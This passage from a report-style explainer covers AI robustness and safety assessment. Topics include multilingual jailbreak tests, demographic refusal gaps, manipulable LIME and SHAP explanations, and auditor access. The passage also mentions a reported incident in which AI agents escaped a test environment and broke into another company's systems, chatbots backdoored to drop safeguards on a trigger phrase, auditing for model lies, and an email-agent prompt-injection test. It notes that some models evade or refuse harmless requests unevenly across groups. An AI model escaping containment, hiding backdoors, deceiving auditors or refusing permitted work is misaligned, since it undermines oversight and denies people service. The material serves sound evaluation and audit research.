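Here θ is the general safety of model *j*, and δ adjusts it for language *L*. β is the difficulty of request *i* in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty of that request in that language. α reflects how well the request separates safe models from unsafe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability.

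A large τ is a reason to read the request, because a translation mistake can cause it. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", so answering it was harmless. Native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. Such mistakes explained some of the most extreme values of τ but only about 1% of the total variation.

Government AI institutes from several countries ran a smaller test with more human checking. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that two open-weight models were usually slightly less safe outside English, with every language within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

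The automated judge was also less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. A judge's errors could therefore create a gap between languages as large as the one the test was meant to detect. The institutes avoided this by using the human verdicts, although most languages had only a few reviewers.

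A low attack success rate can also mean that the chatbot didn't understand the request, so people can get a worse chatbot in their language despite its good safety score. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak test for African languages, counts harmful answers, refusals and failures to engage separately. Attacks in these languages were sometimes no more successful than in English, but models refused less and often failed to engage. *AfriGuard* (2026) warns that garbled output can pass for a refusal and inflate a safety score.

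Small tests also make it hard to compare groups. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language, but each figure comes from only 14 requests. If 35% means 5 refusals, the true rate for Igala could plausibly be from 13% to 65%, and the rate for Yoruba could be from 29% to 82%. The test supports a gap between English and Igala, but it is too small to rank Yoruba and Igala.

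### Who gets refused?

Safeguards can also refuse harmless requests from some groups more often than from others. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open-weight models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. The user either stated an identity, such as "I'm Black Male", or wrote the instruction in plain English, African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish. One model never refused. The other, Gemma 3 12B, almost never refused outright but often evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt.

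| How the user wrote | Evasive responses out of 2,219 |
|---|---|
| Stated that he was Black | 630 |
| AAVE, no stated identity | 116 |
| Plain English, no stated identity | 95 |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 |

Gemma gave evasive responses to slightly more AAVE prompts than plain ones, which doesn't support Haq and Saldías's description of dialect as a "jailbreak" that gets past safety filters. The large difference was between users who stated an identity and those who didn't. Users who said they were white or Singaporean got 848 evasive responses between them, fewer per group than Black users but far more than users who stated no identity. The study used only one invented phrasing per dialect, and a request for the full prompt may reflect confusion rather than caution. The test sentences were ordinary, so the results don't show whether dialect helps harmful requests get past safety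 filters.

Other studies find large gaps in a few models and little or no gap in most. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked models to answer a survey about abortion as people of different backgrounds. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once in three tries for 8.1% of white personas and 75% of those whose race was "Other". No other model refused. *VISTA* (2026) asked six models about photographs of people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time when the person was Asian and 35.4% when the person was Black. Four of the six models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group.

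Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (*No for Some, Yes for Others*, 2025) tested 16 open models on harmless classification tasks, having them answer as one of 15 personas. On the two tasks with sensitive content, models refused 14.7% of the time as a Black person, 12.3% as a white person and 4.3% as a man. Older Llama models produced most of these refusals. Newer Llama and Qwen models rarely refused under any persona, but Gemma got worse between versions. Because the choice of model and task mattered so much, the researchers suspect that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas. Role-played personas are also only a rough stand-in for real users.

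Ordinary bias tests can miss these gaps. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that tests that score the content of answers discard refusals first. A chatbot that refused half of one group's questions and answered the rest politely could therefore look unbiased.

### Reporting results for each group

A report on the system at the start of this section could look like this, with invented clean accuracies:

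| Group | People tested | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 900 | 95% | 80% (77–83%) |
| Smaller | 100 | 90% | 40% (30–50%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 94.5% | 76% (73–79%) |

The table includes clean accuracy because inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack also lower robust accuracy. Here, such errors explain only 5 of the 40 points between the groups, so the smaller group mainly needs better protection against attacks. In Xu's experiment, robust accuracy was 48 points lower for cats than for cars, but mistakes on unaltered images accounted for 29 of those points.

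The group sizes show how far to trust each row. For a group of *n* people with a measured accuracy of *p*, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 40%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way in a group of 100 people and 30 points in a group of ten. If a tester compares 20 equally robust groups, on average one will fall outside its 95% interval by chance, so the worst result needs a second test on new people before anyone acts on it.

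For lending and similar decisions, the report should also separate wrongful approvals from wrongful refusals, since accuracy alone would not reveal the attack on the bank. For chatbots, it should give separate counts of harmful answers, refusals and incoherent responses in each language, along with the judge's error rates for that language.

A tester with a limited budget can get a better estimate for a small group by testing more of its members than a proportional sample would include. Testing 500 people from each group, instead of 900 from the larger and 100 from the smaller, cuts the smaller group's margin of error from about 10 points to 4 and raises the larger group's only from 2.6 to 3.5. The tester then has to weight the groups by their real shares when calculating the overall average, or it would come out at 60% instead of 76%.

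## What do explanations add to the assessment, and can they be trusted?

A table of results for each group can show that a system protects some people less than others, but not why. To find the reason, assessors often turn to *explanations*, accounts of what led a model to a particular output. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (Baker and Xiang, 2023) calls explainability the foundation of every other part of responsible AI, including robustness. Explanations can expose weaknesses that a robustness score doesn't show. But a program produces them, and people can manipulate them as they can manipulate predictions.

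### Two kinds of explanation

*Feature attribution* gives each part of an input a number for how much it contributed to the output. One common method, LIME, makes thousands of altered copies of a loan application, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula *g* to the results:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{x'}\pi_x(x')\,[f(x')-g(x')]^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the model and *x'* is an altered copy. The weight π is larger for copies close to the original, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. The explanation is the set of numbers that *g* attaches to income, debt and so on.

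SHAP, the other common method, divides the difference between this applicant's result and the average result among the applicant's features. Suppose the average applicant has a 50% chance of approval. With this applicant's low income and average debt, the chance would be 40%. With their high debt and average income, it would be 45%. With both low income and high debt, it is 25%. Low income lowers the chance by 10 points if SHAP adds it first and by 20 if it adds it second, so SHAP takes the average and gives income a contribution of −15. The same calculation gives −10 for debt, and the two contributions add up to the full 25-point drop.

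For images, a *gradient map* shows how strongly a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's score for a label. PGD uses nearly the same calculation to attack a model.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "The bank would have approved your loan if your income had been $2,000 higher." It gives the applicant something to act on without describing the rest of the model.

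### Finding the fields that are cheap to change

Attributions can help an assessor find fields that strongly affect the model's output and are easy for an attacker to change. Suppose a bank adds up points for each field, and an applicant is 20 points short of approval.

| Field | Contribution to the score, compared with the average applicant | Points gained by changing it | What the change takes |
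|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −40 | 20, for $2,000 more | A forged payslip |
| Loan purpose | −15 | 25 | A different menu choice |
| Hour of application | −3 | 5 | Waiting until morning |

Income matters most, but loan purpose is the weak point, because an applicant can get approved by changing it with one click. The bank could ask for proof of the purpose or give it less weight. An attribution measures how much the current entry contributed, not how much a different entry would help, so it doesn't reveal this weakness alone. An applicant who had already chosen the best purpose would gain nothing by changing it, so the assessor has to try the changes on many applications.

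Developers can also use attributions during training. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) uses LIME to find misleading features in images and trains the model to rely on them less. It reports better robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without a loss of clean accuracy.

### A counterfactual's distance as a robustness score

The distance from an input to its nearest counterfactual is the minimum adversarial distance. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, therefore use one search both to explain decisions and to measure robustness. Their program starts with random inputs that get a different answer, keeps those closest to the original, and repeatedly mixes and alters them to get closer. The average distance is the model's *CERScore*:

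$$\text{CERScore}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[d(x,c^*)\big]$$

Here $c^*$ is the closest counterfactual found for input *x*. The method needs only black-box access. Like any attack, it gives only an upper bound on the true average.

The team tested three ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 photographs, measuring distance by how different two images look to a person. On this scale, 1 means identical. Inception-v3 scored 1.17, MobileNet 1.08 and ResNet-50 1.06. CLEVER scores put the models in the same order, but this is weak support because two unrelated rankings of three models agree one time in six, and CLEVER is only a rough estimate.

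To compare models trained on different data, Sharma and colleagues divide the score by the average distance between two inputs of the same class. On a set of diabetes records, a neural network scored 0.486 and a decision tree 0.074. The tree's answer changed when a patient's record was moved by about 7% of the average distance between two patients in the same class.

A high score can disadvantage honest applicants who are rejected. A longer distance to approval makes cheating harder, but it also means that these applicants have to change more to be approved. Sharma and colleagues call a group's average distance its *burden*. Among people their model predicted to have low incomes, the burden was highest for those recorded as Black or "Other". An assessor should therefore report distances separately for approved and rejected applicants, and for each group.

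The distance also depends on which changes the search allows. Without limits, the program suggested that one patient lower their body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, which isn't feasible, and that another go from age 34 to 44. Advice for applicants and a security test need different lists of permitted changes, because applicants can't change their age but can enter a false one in a form. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) adds that the suggestion with the shortest distance isn't always the best advice, since distance ignores how many fields a person would have to change.

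### The same advice for honest and dishonest applicants

An applicant who learns that $2,000 more income would be enough can work extra shifts and then reapply, or can reapply with a false income, and the model receives the same form either way.

*Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that counterfactuals and adversarial inputs solve the same mathematical problem. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, work out when methods for the two are equivalent. According to Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, one difference is their relation to the truth. If altering a loan application changes the model's answer, the new answer is an error only if the applicant's ability to repay hasn't changed.

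Suppose 20% of applicants who earn $28,000 default, compared with 12% of those who earn $30,000, and the bank accepts a risk of up to 12%. It advises 100 rejected applicants to raise their income from $28,000 to $30,000. Seventy do so, which lowers their risk to 12%, but thirty falsely report the raise and their risk stays at 20%. The bank should then expect 14.4 defaults (8.4 from the first group and 6 from the second) instead of the 12 it would expect if everyone had been honest. If it retrains its model on these loans, a stated income of $30,000 will look too risky, and the next honest applicant who follows the advice will be rejected.

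*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies this cycle and proposes modelling which changes improve a person's ability to repay and which only raise the score, such as opening dummy credit card accounts. In tests on credit data, this reduced the incentive to cheat. In simulations from *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), advice could lead people to make real improvements when the institutions that gave it also had ways to detect cheating.

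A bank that refused to explain its decisions would make cheating harder, but honest applicants would lose useful advice, and some have a legal right to an explanation. Recommending changes that the bank can verify makes more sense. "Earn $2,000 more" is reasonable advice if the bank checks payslips, while "choose a different loan purpose" mostly helps people who are willing to lie.

### The same prediction with a different explanation

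Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that an attacker can change an explanation without changing the prediction. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and altered each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. They compared maps of the important pixels before and after the alteration, using the simple gradient and two more elaborate methods. The predicted labels stayed the same, and the model's confidence hardly changed.

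Even random changes of this size left less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. Deliberate changes did far more damage. In one example, the network still recognised a truck, but the map now highlighted a cloud above it. The team also attacked a method that explains a prediction by listing the training images that influenced it most. On average, only two of the top five images stayed in the top five.

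*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains why gradient maps can jump like this. Many networks are made of flat pieces joined at edges, so the output changes smoothly across an edge while the gradient changes abruptly. For example, a model might output the higher of an applicant's income and savings scores. If income scores 5.0 and savings 4.9, the result is 5.0 and the gradient attributes it entirely to income. If the savings score rises to 5.1, the result rises by only 0.1, but the gradient now attributes it entirely to savings.

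### Stability and faithfulness

An explanation is *stable* if small changes that leave the prediction alone also leave the explanation alone. One way to measure this is to extend Ghorbani's overlap to the worst case. Let $T_k(x)$ be the *k* most important features for input *x*. Then

$$S_k(x)=\min_{\delta}\ \frac{|T_k(x)\cap T_k(x+\delta)|}{k}$$

where δ can be any change within the budget that keeps the label the same. A value of 1 means that no such change alters the list, and 0 means that some change replaces it completely. An attack can only give an upper bound, as with robust accuracy.

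An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model relied on. Singh and colleagues measured faithfulness as the correlation between the importance LIME gave each field and that field's effect on the model's confidence.

An explanation can be stable or correct without being both. A program that named income as the main reason for every decision would give perfectly stable explanations, even if the model used only postcodes. In the example with income and savings, the explanation flips completely, yet it is correct both times. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that their altered maps correctly show the network's gradients, and that the network itself is fragile. A developer who only smooths the maps could therefore raise the stability score while hiding a real weakness in the network.

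Faithful explanations don't imply a robust model either. In Singh's tests on credit, mortgage and other records, logistic regression usually had the most faithful explanations but was relatively easy to fool. Gradient boosting was usually among the hardest to fool, but its explanations were often among the least faithful.

### A biased model with an innocent explanation

The developer can also be the attacker. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided entirely by race or gender and disguised them so that an auditor's explanations would attribute their decisions to something harmless. They used records of criminal defendants in Florida (COMPAS), American communities, and German loan applicants, and tested each disguise on the 10% of records they had held back.

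| Dataset | Feature that decided | LIME explanations that the disguise diverted | SHAP explanations that the disguise diverted | Decisions unchanged by the SHAP disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 people | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime, 1,994 places | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit, 1,000 people | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The disguise against LIME changed none of the model's decisions on the test records. In one COMPAS case, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the disguise and 0 afterwards, while an irrelevant feature went from 0 to 0.42. The disguise worked less well against SHAP. When it used two irrelevant features, it displaced race as the top-ranked feature in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities.

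The method works because LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, which often look different from real ones. A model that can tell them apart can behave well on the artificial inputs while still behaving badly on real ones.

An auditor could have exposed these models by counting their decisions for each race or gender in real records. Subtler bias would be harder to spot, but the explanation still shouldn't replace the count. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that in some cases, under natural assumptions, an explanation method cannot distinguish a fair model from an unfair one, though it accepts that auditing explanations can still be useful in practice.

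Developers can manipulate counterfactuals too. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models that seemed to require similar changes from men and women who wanted a loan. But when they altered a man's age by half a year, the same search found that much smaller changes would get him approved. Across their loan and crime data, such alterations made the required changes 2 to 20 times smaller for the favoured group, with no loss of model accuracy. The search had missed these smaller changes on the original records, so a CERScore based on it would have made the model look more robust than it was.

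### Why robust models have more readable maps

Gradient maps of ordinary image classifiers often look like random speckle. Tsipras's team reported that the maps of adversarially trained classifiers tend to follow the outlines of objects. Ghorbani and colleagues cite two 2017 studies that linked robustness to better interpretability.

The toy example suggests a reason. The ordinary classifier uses a hundred weak measurements, so its map would be a faint blur, while the robust classifier's map would have a single bright spot. Both maps would be faithful, but the robust classifier's would look simpler because that classifier relies on fewer measurements.

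Something similar may happen inside language models. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found 26% fewer active internal features in an adversarially trained model on one task and 36% fewer on another. But the model was also worse at the second task, so some of that difference may reflect weaker performance.

A readable map doesn't show that the model classifies images as a person would. In Reznik's experiment, robust classifiers still labelled many pictures differently from people. A map that outlines a dog also doesn't show which part of the dog affected the classification, or whether an attack could change the map. An assessor who prefers the tidier map may be rewarding it for matching their expectations.

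### Do newer methods resist manipulation?

LIME and SHAP remain easy to fool. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with disguised models. In nine of ten tests, LIME or SHAP ranked race or gender first in at most 5% of cases. The team's own method did so in more than 89% of cases in every test, and in 100% of cases in six tests.

Their method learns how much each field helps to predict the output, using only real inputs and the system's existing outputs, so it never runs the artificial tests that the disguise detects. But the disguises targeted LIME and SHAP, and a developer who knew about the new method might find another way to mislead it. A field can also predict a decision without causing it. If postcodes closely track income, the method might rank postcode highly even though changing it would do nothing for an applicant. This makes the method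 more useful for detecting discrimination than for finding fields an attacker can exploit.

Some auditors cannot run the system, so they train a substitute on its past outputs and explain the substitute instead. Rawal and colleagues repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings with five substitutes, which were all 69% to 72% accurate. SHAP always ranked Amazon's own brand as the most important feature, but the order of the other features depended on the substitute, so that order is poor evidence about Amazon's system.

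In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiplied LIME's and SHAP's results together. The combination resisted the disguise better than either method alone when the disguise was only moderately good at recognising artificial inputs, but gradually failed as the disguise improved. They acknowledge that they didn't test a disguise built for the combination, so the result may be too optimistic.

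Developers can make gradient maps more stable, but the usual methods make training take about four times as long, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026). The paper's alternative, training in larger steps, adds almost no time. However, the improvement often didn't carry over to *attention maps*, which show how heavily a model weights different parts of an input, and the method sometimes made those maps less stable. Developers therefore have to test the kind of explanation that users will see.

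### Do explanations help people catch manipulated inputs?

None of these studies tested whether explanations help people notice a manipulated input. Rawal and colleagues compared explanations of predicted court rulings with the passages that law students had marked as important. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and guessing gives about 0.5, their method scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74 and LIME 0.62. But an explanation can match the passages people consider important without helping them spot a forged document.

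There is reason to expect only limited help from explanations. If one applicant really earns $30,000 and another falsely claims to, and their forms are otherwise identical, a faithful explanation of the model's decision will be the same for both. The explanation might still help a loan officer decide what to check. If income was the deciding factor, calling the employer is worthwhile, but the officer might then overlook a false entry elsewhere on the form.

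A bank could test whether explanations help its loan officers detect lies by giving the officers 200 old applications, 20 of them with false entries, and showing explanations to half of the officers. Suppose the officers without explanations caught 10 of the 20 false applications and wrongly suspected 9 of the 180 honest ones, while those with explanations caught 14 and wrongly suspected 27. The officers with explanations would have caught four more false applications but wrongly suspected 18 more honest ones. In practice, probably fewer than one in ten applicants lie, so officers would wrongly suspect even more honest applicants for each additional lie they caught.

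## How much about a system and its tests should be open?

What an assessor can find out depends on what the provider lets them see. Researchers who audited Amazon's product rankings, for example, had to explain substitute models because they couldn't run the real system. Openness can mean publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters), the testers' prompts and code, the results, or the technical standards behind the test. A provider or tester can publish any of these without the others, and the choice affects who benefits and who is put at risk.

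| What is open | Who gains | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Outside researchers, and firms that want to adapt the model | The provider, which can't recall copies, and users of similar systems, because attackers can practise on the open one |
| Test prompts and code | Other testers, who can repeat the test and find mistakes | Buyers, if developers train their models on the prompts, and users of systems on which the attacks still work |
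| Test results | Buyers, users and affected people | Providers with poor scores, and users of a system that attackers now know is weak |
| Standards | Small providers, and anyone who wants to check a claim of compliance | Standards bodies that live partly on sales |

### Should security depend on secrecy?

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. An army can replace a stolen key much faster than a whole cipher. *Kerckhoffs's principle* is now the general rule that security shouldn't depend on a secret design.

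Keeping a retrained model secret wasn't enough to protect Gmail's malware scanner from attacks prepared on a substitute model. An AI model also has nothing quite like a cryptographic key that its developer can replace. Its weaknesses are in the weights, and retraining may reproduce them.

Critics of full openness worry about the time between publication and repair. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker and waits for a fix before publishing. A jailbreak may have no fix, and Maple and colleagues note that nobody can centrally repair an open-weight model. They suggest asking whether a publication only documents a weakness or greatly reduces the effort, skill or resources needed to exploit it. Because nobody can take back a published result, they judged their own releases by the worst realistic harm instead of the expected harm.

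These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, developers should assume that attackers know how a defence works, but nobody has to release a working attack. A developer could explain how its filter works and report that role-play prompts get past it 30% of the time, while keeping the prompts private until a fix is ready.

### What does an assessor learn from each kind of access?

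*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can do with different kinds of access. With black-box access, they can run test sets, write attacks by hand and try attacks prepared on other models. But failed attacks don't rule out a weakness, and some weaknesses are almost impossible to find this way. For example, someone may have trained a chatbot to drop its safeguards whenever a prompt contains a certain odd phrase, which an auditor is very unlikely to guess.

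Black-box auditors also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it, so they don't know what would happen if the filter failed. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access lets auditors use gradients to find attacks, look for hidden abilities by training the model further, and study its internal signals. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but white-box access also lets them check whether they can tell from the model's internal signals if a user has called themselves liberal or conservative. If the signals are the same for both groups, the model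 is very unlikely to treat them differently.

Auditors with outside-the-box access, meaning access to documents and development records, can learn where a weakness came from and where to look for others. If the records show that all the people who rated a chatbot's answers came from one country, an auditor has a reason to test it on users from elsewhere. Auditors who can see the developer's own test results can also avoid repeating work and spend their time on what the developer left out.

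Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access, because it protects trade secrets, costs less than other kinds of access, and lets auditors reuse the same test on different systems and after retraining. It also provides evidence of how the system behaves rather than a document's description of what someone intended. They accept that black-box tests can't reveal whether a developer followed good practice, and that auditors often need more access.

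How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their access to the system, number of queries and size. In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries typically reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the classifier's outputs, so an auditor mostly needs to see many of them.

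In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Seeing internal signals helped, because they are harder to match to the wrong input.

The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. The score is the chance that the auditor rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The auditors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no internal signals, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one layer of internal signals, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and that layer. But when Goyal and colleagues tested the best-equipped auditors on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more access sometimes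 made the results worse.

None of these tasks measures resistance to attack, and the classifiers in the first two were tiny, with five inputs each. One indication for robustness comes from Mądry's image classifier, which scored 14 points lower under white-box attack than under attacks prepared on a copy. An audit without white-box access would therefore have missed many failures.

### Open weights help testers and attackers

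Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run white-box tests without asking the provider. Goyal's team could study lies inside four language models only because those models were open. Open weights also make it harder for a provider to suppress a bad result. MLCommons' rules allowed the providers of the eight open-weight models in its jailbreak benchmark to decline publication only if their licences or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

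Attackers can use the same access, and the attacks they develop may also work on other systems. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, studied *purifiers*, programs that clean up an image before it reaches a classifier. They prepared attacks on one publicly available purifier and tried the altered images on eight others, without querying or looking inside those eight. With changes of at most 4/255, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

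Wang and colleagues put the same classifier behind every purifier to isolate the purifiers' effect, so their attacker in effect knew half of the target system, and a real one would probably do worse. Attacks prepared on a weak purifier also worked poorly against stronger ones. Still, a provider that keeps its own weights secret may be exposed if someone else publishes a similar defence. Switching at random between several purifiers may not help either, since one altered image can fool many of them.

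Open weights also let people remove a model's safeguards. In experiments that Casper and colleagues cited in 2024, further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training of large language models. The provider can't prevent this once the weights are public, and a separate safeguard program, such as a filter, is even easier to leave out. A jailbreak score for an open-weight model therefore describes the version the testers downloaded. A firm that adapts such a model, as almost half of the practitioners in Grosse's survey did, has to test its own version.

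Closing the weights makes this kind of tampering harder but also shuts out testers who have no agreement with the provider. The case for openness is strongest where a model can do little damage without its safeguards. If a model could help someone build a weapon, its provider has more reason to offer access only to selected auditors.

### Secret tests and controlled access

A developer can train a model on published test prompts, which raises its score without making it more robust. Developers can also tune a model to score well with a published judge. MLCommons therefore divides the more than 24,000 prompts per language in its general safety benchmark into a public practice set and a private official set. If a chatbot gave unsafe responses to 2% of the practice prompts and 11% of equally difficult private ones, the difference would suggest that its developer had trained it to do well on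 the practice prompts.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, though. Chouldechova's team found harmless questions in a jailbreak test because they could read its requests. Outsiders can't check the attacks in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark this way, because it keeps its attack prompts, its code and much of its judge private. It does publish the judge's scoring rules and error rates.

MLCommons also withholds some results. It publishes each system's overall grade, but not, for example, how often the system responded unsafely to requests about self-harm. Maple and colleagues explain that detailed figures should come with margins of error, which they can't yet calculate properly. Child-safety experts told them that each system's results on child sexual exploitation would be useful to organisations that respond to it, and MLCommons expects to publish these in future.

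Testers can compromise by keeping the evidence private but showing it to people who are allowed to check it. MLCommons stores its prompts, responses and scoring records for authorised auditors and researchers. By October 2026, such checks had included a review of the attack programs by an MLCommons member organisation, which is useful but not fully independent.

Providers can give auditors controlled access to models in much the same way. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests on the provider's servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at its offices under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders can examine even very sensitive sites, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. An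 auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

Companies still have a lot of control over what outside auditors see and publish. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was done by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

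Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with negotiations over such reports, who said that in early October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it only removes confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major cuts. Readers of an audit should look for that disclosure and for a list of what the auditors asked to see but didn't get.

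### Can the public read the standards?

A provider's claim that it tested its system according to a recognised standard is hard to check if the standard costs money to read. Tamponi and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, and that it was not publicly available because of copyright. It gives a general overview of ways to assess neural networks, so even someone who bought it wouldn't learn what score is good enough.

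European courts have been moving towards free access to standards. In March 2024, as *Is it really all about the money* explains, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that *harmonised standards*, which companies can follow to show that they comply with EU law, form part of that law and should be free to read. The ruling threatens the income of standards bodies, which rely on sales to pay for their work. In April 2026, the court extended this reasoning to international standards, as Clarke-Williams (2026) reported in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access*. That case began when a Dutch anti-smoking foundation asked the authorities to enforce limits on cigarette emissions, which are measured by ISO methods under EU law. CEN and CENELEC (2026), two of the European standards bodies, stress that the judgment did not affect copyright protection.

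Standards bodies still often sell their standards, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian news report from October 2026. The European Commission has proposed free online access to about 3,650 harmonised standards, out of some 27,000 European standards. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU still have to examine the proposal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Even if the proposal is adopted, a general document such as ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 might stay behind a paywall unless an EU law gives it legal effect.

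Free access to the finished text of a standard also doesn't reveal who shaped it. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency in how standards bodies develop AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What could a deployer or an affected person use?

Most deployers don't need the attack prompts or the weights. They need to know which threat model the testers used, when they ran the test, how many attempts they made and which failures remain. A provider could publish all of this for an email agent in a few sentences (the details are invented):

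"We tested version 3 on 2 November 2026 against instructions hidden in the text of incoming emails. The attackers could see the agent's actions but not its internals. They made 100 attempts at each of 50 goals and achieved four of the goals at least once. In three of these four, the agent forwarded an attachment to a stranger. We did not test instructions hidden in images."

A company that receives many scanned documents would learn from this that the test doesn't cover its main risk. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that a test's results are informative outside its specific settings. The company could also compare the 100 attempts with the number of suspicious emails it would let through before blocking the sender, and stop the agent from forwarding attachments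 without approval.

The date matters because providers change their systems often. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change. For the email agent, the result could expire when the provider releases version 4 or gives the agent a new tool.

Known failures are the most useful information for a deployer and the most sensitive to publish. Attackers can learn from the notice above that attachments are worth trying, although not how to use them. The provider could warn its customers first, give them a few weeks to restrict forwarding, and then publish the notice.

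People who are judged with the help of a system need different details. Suppose a bank's check for false income claims often flags honest people with irregular earnings. A self-employed applicant who knew this could send tax records with the application, or ask a loan officer to review a rejection. The law requires some disclosures about high-risk systems, but a bank could publish this warning without being required to, and it would do little to help anyone cheat.

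## How is a high-risk system assessed under the law?

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must make sure the system is accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The Act doesn't set a minimum score for any of these, so the provider has to choose the tests and the pass marks. For credit-scoring systems, the provider also judges the results.

### What Article 15 requires

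The main provision, Article 15, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*).

Paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, such as a clerk's typing mistake. One way to achieve this is with a backup, such as a simpler model that takes over when the main one fails.

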